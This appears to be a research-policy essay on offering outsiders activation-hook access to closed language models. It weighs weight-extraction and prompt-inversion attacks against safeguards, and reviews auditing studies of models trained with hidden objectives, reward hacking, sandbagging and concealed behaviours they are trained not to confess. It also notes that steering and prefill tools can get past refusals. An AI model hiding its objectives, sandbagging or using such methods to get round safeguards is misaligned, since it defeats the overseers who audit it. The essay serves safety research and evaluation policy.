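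Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether outputs can narrow down G. Because the model rescales z to a fixed length, its logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the weights. They fitted this ellipse accurately for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so it would take about a billion times as long for babbage, which is 32 times as wide. Even a perfect fit would determine G only up to a rotation, and Carlini and colleagues argue that outputs can't reveal that rotation. An API that returned z would remove this ambiguity.

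The final matrix holds about 0.4% of the parameters in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. It has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million. The share is larger in small models with big vocabularies, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where it is about 6.6%. Nobody can run a model with only this matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. They also saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because the other layers contain non-linear steps.

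### Weights in deeper layers

Before the first layer, the residual stream consists of rows copied from the embedding table, so a hook there returns some of the model's weights directly. A provider that wants to keep these weights secret has to start its hooks at least one layer later.

Recording the residual stream before and after a middle layer gives many equations in that layer's weights. A layer of a conventional transformer has roughly 12d² weights, or about 200 million at the width of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 4,096. Each token supplies 4,096 numbers, so about 49,000 tokens would give as many equations as unknowns. A volume limit loose enough for probing would allow a dataset that small. But the equations are non-linear, and having enough of them doesn't mean anyone can solve them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete parameter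 recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters.

The best evidence on deeper layers comes from *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), which studied small transformer image classifiers with a width of 64 and 128 neurons in each MLP. The paper assumes that a user can submit any vector to one MLP and read its exact output. The output's curvature depends on the weight vectors of the MLP's first matrix, so a user can recover the directions of those vectors by measuring it.

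They used 8,193 such queries to recover directions whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function (1 would be a perfect match). They then fitted the MLP's remaining parameters to 12,000 ordinary input–output pairs and put their copy into the original classifier. The altered classifier agreed with the original on 93% to 95% of images and lost at most 1.24 percentage points of accuracy.

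The number of queries is 2d² + 1, so one MLP in a model with a width of 10,000 would need 200 million, which would return 4 TB. Separating the weight vectors is also much harder at that size, and Hasan and Vassilev tested only small classifiers. Their user also controls the MLP's input directly, whereas steering changes the residual stream, which the model normalises before the MLP receives it. The normalisation adds its own bending, which an attacker would have to separate from the MLP's. A provider can therefore reduce the exposure considerably by offering hooks on the residual stream but not directly on the MLP's input.

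Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that a number of chosen inputs proportional to d² is enough to recover a simplified attention model with one head. With several heads, inputs and outputs can't determine the weights without further assumptions, since different weights can produce identical behaviour. This protects a provider less than it seems to, because a copy that always behaves like the original is just as useful, even if its weights differ.

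### Width and depth

The length of a raw residual-stream activation vector is the model's width, and a complete list of hook points reveals the number of layers. Together they give a fair estimate of a conventional model's size. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the layers contain roughly 12 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 6.4 billion parameters, and the embedding and unembedding matrices add about a billion. The estimate fails for mixture-of-experts models because width and depth don't reveal how many experts each layer has.

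An activation API would reveal a model's exact width in its first response. Without activations, outsiders can already estimate width, depth and parameter count, but not well. Ellis and colleagues did so using only the log-probability of each chosen token and the server's response time. Across 32 open-weight models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%, and they needed more than 200 billion tokens, or over $200,000 at a dollar per million.

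A provider could disguise both the layer count and the width of its model. It could hide the layer count by naming hook points by relative depth, such as "40% of the way up". Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide by adding extra dimensions to its final layer and filling them with small random values. A server could pad the activations it returns in the same way. Probes would still work, since training would give the meaningless entries little weight, especially with a ridge penalty.

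### Activations as a copy of the text

Activations reveal more about the input text than about the model's weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Exceptions require particular combinations of weights that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activation.

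Researchers have recovered users' text from a model's activations. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, only one token in the vocabulary fits. Using the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds. They also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that storing activations is in effect storing the user's text and should carry the same data-protection duties.

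Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that withholding a model's weights does little to protect prompts from someone who can read its activations. They considered an outside safety auditor who is allowed to read activations and secretly keeps them. The auditor can use activations from their own texts to train a second model that translates activations into text. This method reconstructed prompts of about 1,000 tokens with an F1 score of 81.6 out of 100, where missing or wrong tokens lower the score. With access to the weights, the researchers reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a score of 86.88.

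A model's outputs reveal much less than its activations. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) recovered natural text of at most 17 tokens from a model's logits, even with access to its weights. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson et al., 2025) used the probabilities from several generation steps to recover hidden prompts, raising the exact recovery rate from 17% to 60% in one case. By contrast, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes GPT-2's last-layer activations as just as sensitive as the original text.

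Reconstructing text from activations poses no privacy risk when researchers submit their own text, since it would only return what they sent. The risk arises when the activations come from someone else's text. For example, if a hook reads the wrong rows of a shared batch, the researcher receives activations equivalent to another customer's message. Separate copies of the model for research would prevent this, but researchers then couldn't measure false alarms on real use.

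Many products place a confidential system prompt before the user's message, and every later activation depends on it. Even if a server returned activations only for the user's own tokens, they could reveal information about the prompt. A research service should therefore run the model without a system prompt or let researchers write their own.

Steering can weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that lets users write to activations needs to check the steered model's outputs for misuse.

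### What the safeguards cost researchers

An API that returns one probe score per token instead of an activation can still disclose the activation. Each score measures the activation along a direction the user chose, so in a stream with 10,000 dimensions, scores along 10,000 independent directions for the same token determine the activation completely. Finished probes can also disclose information about activations. A difference-of-means probe trained on one text per class is the difference between two activations. The server therefore has to limit the number of directions a user can apply to one token and require a minimum number of texts per class.

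Those limits don't reduce the accuracy of standard probes, because the server can fit them, but researchers lose most of the error analysis that raw activations allow. They also can't train SAEs outside the server. Even using an SAE with a million features requires a million scores per token, 100 times as many as are needed to reconstruct the activation.

Limits on volume have a similar effect. A company may guard against theft of a model's weights by capping how much data can leave its servers. Activations don't contain the weights, but researchers collecting them in bulk would reach the same cap, because activations can take up more space than the model. At two bytes per number, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 GB, and so do the activations of about two million tokens at a single layer. Goodfire's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking take up 33 TB, compared with about 2 TB for the model's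 weights.

If a provider capped each project's activation downloads at 1% of the model's size, a project could download 20 GB from a 2 TB model. That is enough for many probing studies at one layer, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires 500 times as much.

Controls on users do not restrict research methods. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, recommends vetting users, logging and reviewing their sessions, looking for suspicious patterns of queries, and issuing credentials that expire. Such checks could catch someone who submits millions of unrelated vectors, since a steering study needs far fewer. They burden researchers who have no institution to vouch for them, and anyone testing the provider's own monitors, because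 the logs would show the provider which weaknesses the tester was looking for. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes combining technical measures of this kind with physical and legal ones.

Hurel and colleagues also rate read access to model internals as a high risk for theft, and write access as a high risk for tampering and for bypassing safety measures. Both ratings are probably too high for an activation API. Their "read" category combines activations with weights, and the theft they describe is the direct copying of weights. Their "write" category includes fine-tuning and permanent changes to the model, whereas a steering hook's effect ends with the run.

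Removing hook points targets the leaks more precisely. A provider could offer only the residual stream at middle layers, leaving out the embedding layer, the final activation z, and the inputs and outputs of each MLP. Many probes would work nearly as well, since the best layer is often near the middle, as it was for evaluation awareness. Probes that read every layer, like Anthropic's misuse probe, would no longer work. Researchers could still train SAEs on the available layers, but they could not train transcoders or build attribution graphs.

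Adding noise protects less. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including noise and lower numerical precision, and none stopped an attacker who lacked the weights unless it also badly damaged the model's answers. In the systems they studied, the model continues from the altered activations. A research service could instead add noise only to the copy it sends out, which would leave the model's answers unaffected but make researchers' measurements noisier. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and noise greatly reduced the recovery of weights until they adjusted their measurements, after which the similarity rose again to 0.92 and 0.91.

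### A secret rotation

A provider might try to hide the activations' coordinates instead. It could choose a secret rotation matrix R, keep it fixed, and return Rh in place of every activation h. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, a probe w on the original activations has an exact counterpart Rw on the rotated ones:

(Rw) · (Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w · h.

For example, h = (3, 1) and w = (2, −1) give a score of 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (1, 2), and the score is still 5.

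Researchers can train probes on rotated activations without knowing the rotation R, because training finds the rotated probe direction Rw directly. If θ is the difference between the original class means, the difference between the rotated class means is Rθ. Ridge and logistic probes get the same scores as before, since the usual penalty depends only on the length of w, which rotation doesn't change. SAEs also work on rotated activations. If encoder W, decoder D and bias c solve the original problem, then WRᵀ, RD and Rc give the same features and reconstruction error. For steering, the server would rotate the user's vector back before adding it. Using a different rotation at each layer would, however, break experiments that carry a vector from one layer to another.

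Probing still works on rotated activations, but the protection is weak, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle. It hides only the basis, meaning which direction each coordinate refers to, and leaves the width visible. The translation attack tested by Dong and colleagues would still work, because the attacker can train on pairs of text and rotated activations. At the final layer, someone with rotated activations and logits would recover URᵀ instead of U, which gives exactly the same logits when applied to Rz.

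The rotation prevents the direct comparison between activations and a known set of weights used in the reconstructions by Nikolaou and colleagues. This helps only a little if the hosted model is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight one, because an attacker can run the same texts through the open-weight model, match the two sets of activations and estimate R.

The table shows what each safeguard leaves possible for a researcher who trains probes or SAEs.

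| Safeguard | Probing | SAE training |
|---|---|---|
| Only scores and finished probes, with limits per token and per class | Works for standard probes; hinders error analysis and new designs | Ruled out, unless the provider trains the SAE |
| Download limit of 20 GB per project | Works at one layer, for up to a million activations | Ruled out |
| Vetting, logging and expiring credentials | Works | Works |
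| Residual stream at middle layers only | Works, except for probes that read every layer | Works at those layers |
| Separate copies without customer traffic | Works, but can't measure false alarms on real use | Works, on public text |
| Noise | Gets worse as the noise grows | Gets worse as the noise grows |
| Fixed secret rotation | Works | Works |

Only the first two safeguards rule out SAE training, because they limit how much activation data leaves the server. A provider could make an exception for a few vetted groups or host SAEs itself. If it hosted them, it would have to keep the dictionary D private, because anyone with both D and the feature strengths could approximately reconstruct the activations.

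## Open models, output-only methods and supervised access as alternatives

An activation API is worth its expense and the information it leaks only if it lets researchers learn things they couldn't learn otherwise. They can already download an open-weight model and run any experiment on it, or test a closed model by sending prompts and reading the answers. A few outside researchers also negotiate supervised access with a developer.

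### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

For their 2024 paper on NNsight, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 had studied weak models although better open ones existed. One likely reason is that researchers lacked the hardware to run large models. The team's shared service, NDIF, was meant to provide it.

Open models have become harder to run as they have grown. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 TB. Running it with vLLM takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article covers a report in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calls such models open but says most people who hold them cannot run them. A group without the GPUs needs a hosted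 service even for an open model, but any university or company with enough hardware could run that service because the weights are public.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

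This lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September.

Some measures show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions are public but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Public questions can end up in training data, which may inflate the open models' scores. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, and in November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months because of tighter chip controls and stronger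 defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

Open models' lag of three to nine months is a mild handicap for much interpretability research. Researchers have found even scale-dependent effects in open-weight models, including that deception probes work better on larger models and that only large models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. If a behaviour depends mainly on capability, an open model will probably show it within a year or so. But waiting doesn't give outsiders access to closed models. Someone who wants to know why Claude gave a particular answer, or which attacks Google's misuse probes miss, has to study the closed model itself or show that another model works the same way.

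### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well one model can stand in for another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five of the smaller Llama and Qwen models themselves and treated the other six as closed. Those six appear to be two GPT models, one Gemini model and three larger Llama models used through hosted services, so only half of them are closed in the usual sense.

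Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts they calculated

ℓ(x) = log P(positive answer) − log P(negative answer),

which a customer can work out from log-probabilities alone. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, ran it again, and recorded the change,

Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

A large Δℓ means the sentence mattered to the answer. They tested 27,516 sentences and other segments this way on each model. To compare two models, they fitted a straight line predicting one model's numbers from the other's and calculated r², the share of the variation that the line explains. An r² of 1 means perfect agreement up to a change of scale, and 0 means no agreement.

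The table gives the median r² over pairs of models. Chlenski and colleagues could measure the last three rows only where they had access to internals.

| What they compared | Open with open | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (ℓ) | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence (Δℓ) | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | – |
| How far each deletion moved the final activation | 0.843 | – |
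| How closely that movement lined up with the answer | 0.201 | – |

Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed about which sentences led to it. The r² of 0.40 is well above the 0.175 from shuffling the effects and well below the 0.913 or more from repeating the same measurements. Across pairs of open and closed models, r² ranged from 0.03 to 0.56. Open models matched closed models at least as well as they matched each other, so the disagreement seems to come from differences between models in general.

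The higher agreement on predictions is partly an artefact of pooling questions with different answers. Suppose one model scores three questions whose answer is yes at 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them at 4, 3 and 4. These scores are uncorrelated. If we add three questions whose answer is no, with the same scores negated, r² over all six rises to 0.94, because both models separate the yes questions from the no questions. The inflation is milder in the real data. Over all eleven models, the median r² for questions whose answer was yes was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for the effects of deletions. For the other questions, it was 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only prompts that both models got right, the effects agreed better than the predictions did. That test also removes much of the variation in the predictions, so they offer it only as a diagnostic.

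The attention row shows the risk of interpreting an open model in place of a closed one. The models that could be inspected all attended to much the same sentences, but an open model's attention explained about 0.1% of the variation in which sentences mattered to a closed model. Someone who compared attention patterns would conclude that the models worked alike, and would therefore explain the closed model's answers wrongly.

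An open model was a better stand-in for GPT-4o when one sentence clearly settled the question. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen 2.5-14B picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen picked it 47% of the time. Agreement between models was also lower when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, with the median r² for the effects across all pairs of models falling from 0.451 to 0.168.

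They did not test whether probes transfer from one model to another. A probe can't transfer directly, because two models usually have activations of different lengths, and even where the lengths match, the same coordinate means different things in each. But a finding might transfer, for instance that a linear probe at a middle layer can detect a high-stakes request. Checking that would require training the same kind of probe on the closed model's activations. An API that returned activations from a single layer would be enough, and researchers could use it to learn which of their results on open models they can trust elsewhere.

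A researcher without access to a closed model's internals can feed its conversations to an open model and probe the open model as it processes them. This should work for properties of the text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. It can't reveal whether the closed model represented its own statement as false, because the open model receives only the text.

### Searching for hidden behaviour with and without internals

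In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers in training). They then ran an auditing game, in which four teams with different access to the model tried to find what was hidden. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

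The losing team had access to neither the internals nor the training data, which the winners could search. With one team per condition, the result can't separate the effects of the internals, the data and the team's skill, though it is often read as support for deeper access.

A second game supported internal tools less than its organisers hoped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to work out which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. Probes, SAEs and fuzzing, which injects noise into the model, all showed promise, but the researchers explored these uses after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They say this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

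Games with people are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions the target and uses tools the experimenters supply. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 targets.

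The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table gives the success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report across all targets.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
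| Making the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of those three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The output-only tools in the second, third and fourth rows beat every tool that used activations. Activation oracles and a second type of steering were the best internal tools, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs helped little. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions.

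How the experimenters trained a target model mattered as much as the tools. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker of the two methods of training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best output-only tool found the hidden behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because completing raw text resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On the hardest targets, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

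Some of the failures were the agent's fault. In one case, an SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which pointed towards the model's hidden habit of writing code that passes only the known tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might have got more out of the same features. In another case, the SAE helped the agent find a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. With two of the output-only tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

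The winning output-only tools rely on writing part of the model's answer for it, making it write the user's side of the conversation, and running it without any chat formatting. Sheshadri and colleagues treat all of these as additions to what a chat interface allows. A provider could offer them much more cheaply than hooks and with less risk to its weights, but they are also good ways of getting past a model's refusals.

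### When the model doesn't explain itself

AuditBench can't show whether internal tools fail because activations hold little useful information or because the answer was easy to get by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations by controlling how honestly a model explains itself. They fine-tuned 720 small models (Gemma-2-2B) to make yes/no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about its situation and decides whether to violate a safety policy, using a rule that depends on three of those facts, such as whether logging is off.

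One set of models learned to give the true rule as their reason, another learned to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and the rest had no training in giving reasons. An agent saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in other cases.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information (in nats) that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond the decisions already seen, the model's own explanation and the new case. Then

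gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If the model's explanation already settles the decision, I is zero and no internal tool can help. When I is above zero, the bound is loose, because a gain of five percentage points requires a minimum of only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats in an evenly balanced yes/no decision.

The experiments matched the theory. When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or none, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing also read the model's internals, but they gave no reliable benefit on the same ten cases. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, whereas gradients tracked which facts changed the decision.

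That result counts against an API that only reads activations, because the information it exposes most easily was the least useful here, and the useful kind needed a backward pass. But a provider could compute gradients on its own servers and send back very little data, since a gradient score for each of ten facts is only ten numbers per prompt. An automated search of 78 experiments over about 25 hours found only small improvements on the gradient methods, and the models were tiny by current standards.

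*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern from tests of an auditing agent, which tried to recover a bias that the experimenters had planted in each of a set of models. The agent did better with output-only tools on models that mentioned the bias more often in their own text (rank correlation 0.79), so auditors have less need for internals when a model reveals more in its output. Developers have found that some recent models are better at solving problems without written reasoning. If that trend continues, the output-only results from 2026 will overstate how well prompting works on later models.

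Internal tools have also outperformed output-only methods. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who gave an agent the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

All these experiments test one use of internals, finding an unknown behaviour. They provide little evidence about monitoring for a known behaviour, where probes take little compute and already work in commercial products, and none about explaining how a model computes an answer, for which there is no output-only substitute. Results on planted behaviours may also not carry over to natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, so real faults may be harder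 to find with internal tools than the planted ones.

### What Europe asks for

Some outsiders may gain a legal basis for access to model internals before any company sells an API with activation hooks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities and assess systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers that sign the code commit to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

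The Code does not say what counts as appropriate in a given case. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed an interpretation in January 2026, with one access level for each phrase:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the Code |
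|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

These are the researchers' own proposals, which neither regulators nor companies have to accept. On this reading, a developer could satisfy the Code for a low-risk model without giving evaluators access to any activations. Only AL3 clearly includes gradients and full access to internal states.

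An activation API would span the upper two levels. Hurel and colleagues, whose report uses the same levels, put partial access to selected activations in AL2 and full access to internal states in AL3. They list fine-tuning as AL2's form of write access and reserve full write access for AL3, so steering seems to belong in the same class as editing the weights. A company that wanted to offer steering to evaluators would probably have to argue that steering needs its own category because a hook's effect ends with the run.

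Short deadlines are as much of an obstacle as limited access. *Expanding External Access* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week is enough to run a prepared set of probes, but hardly enough to learn which layers carry a signal, train controls and investigate unexpected results. A standing API would let researchers do that work on the released model and repeat it on the next one. The Code covers evaluators and wouldn't help an academic group that wanted to study a model for its own sake.

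### Which risks come with which access

Hurel and colleagues rated eight kinds of security risk for each type of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A risk is high when the access is the main means of attack, medium when it clearly helps, and low when it contributes indirectly. The table shows three of their types of access.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
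|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Working out how to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past safety measures | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
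| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change. The column for queries is a useful benchmark because companies already sell query access to millions of people. Query access carries a higher risk of getting past safety measures than reading internals does.

The high rating for accidental exposure, like those for theft and tampering, comes largely from features that an activation API can leave out. When Hurel and colleagues rate read access for accidental exposure, they have in mind a misplaced weight file or a leak of the architecture. A researcher who never receives the weights can't misplace them, though a file of raw activations would still need protection.

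### Outsiders who have worked on developers' models

Outside evaluators are common, but they mostly see outputs. The UK AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that companies' access policies differ widely and that some allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. Documented cases of outsiders examining the internals of a closed model are harder to find.

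The arrangement closest to a full programme of supervised access is OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with outside assessors, under which Goodfire's researchers will work inside the company. The company chose the participants, and the arrangement depends on OpenAI's continued consent.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it had approved, and someone soon posted the full model publicly on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Developers can reasonably cite this leak as a reason not to give weights to outsiders. It also supports offering hooks, since researchers running their experiments on Meta's servers would not have had a copy of the weights to leak.

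Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models without special access, but OpenAI then restricted its API, so the main effect on other researchers was to reduce their access.

### The argument over equal access

Some researchers argue that outsiders should be able to use the same kinds of tools on a model as its developer's staff, because developers make claims about their models that others can't verify. For example, Google and Anthropic use probes as safeguards and publish the probes' error rates. Outsiders can attack the finished product, but they can't train their own probes on the same activations to see what the developer's probes miss.

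*Expanding External Access* gives two further reasons. Developers face commercial pressure and can choose which results to publish, but an evaluator with stable access to a fixed version of the model can repeat a test and catch selective reporting. Deeper access should also reduce false negatives and false positives, because evaluators can find dangerous capabilities that prompting misses and check whether an alarming result is real. Hurel and colleagues also cite the concern that very strict limits on access could concentrate power in a few companies and stifle critical research.

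Developers have several reasons to refuse, the first of which is security. Evaluators who work for competing companies could unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Attackers can also get in through a trusted partner. In August 2025, thieves stole the access tokens that the chatbot company Salesloft used to connect to its customers' Salesforce systems, and copied large amounts of those customers' data. A developer that offered an activation API to hundreds of academics would have to protect all of their accounts.

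Another reason is the staff time it takes. Someone has to vet the evaluators, negotiate terms, review the logs and answer questions, and few companies can spare people who know how. Evaluators may also publish findings that embarrass the company. From the public's point of view, that is a poor reason to refuse access, since evaluations are partly meant to find such things.

*Expanding External Access* concludes that companies can probably manage the security and staffing problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, separation of duties and a single contact person for each evaluation. One of its main suggestions is structured access, in which evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools through an API without receiving the parameters. It expresses less confidence in cryptographic protections. Secure enclaves, which run a computation in isolated hardware so that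 neither side can see the other's secrets, still require all parties to be online at once, and such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

An API with activation hooks would reduce the staff time needed for outside access more than it would reduce the security risk. A supervised project takes developer staff time for every new group, while hooks on a shared server need a large initial investment and then routine upkeep. The API would also reach people whom developers would not invite in, including doctoral students and critics of the company. These users have the least to lose if an account is misused, and a cautious security team would approve them last.

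How much weight the benefits of activation hooks deserve depends on what outsiders would use them for. For finding hidden behaviours, a developer could cite AuditBench to argue that a better prompting interface would find more than hooks would, with much less risk, and the evidence so far supports this. The case for hooks is strongest for monitoring. Developers increasingly depend on probes for this, and outsiders cannot use a prompting interface to measure how well a probe on a particular closed model holds up against new attacks.
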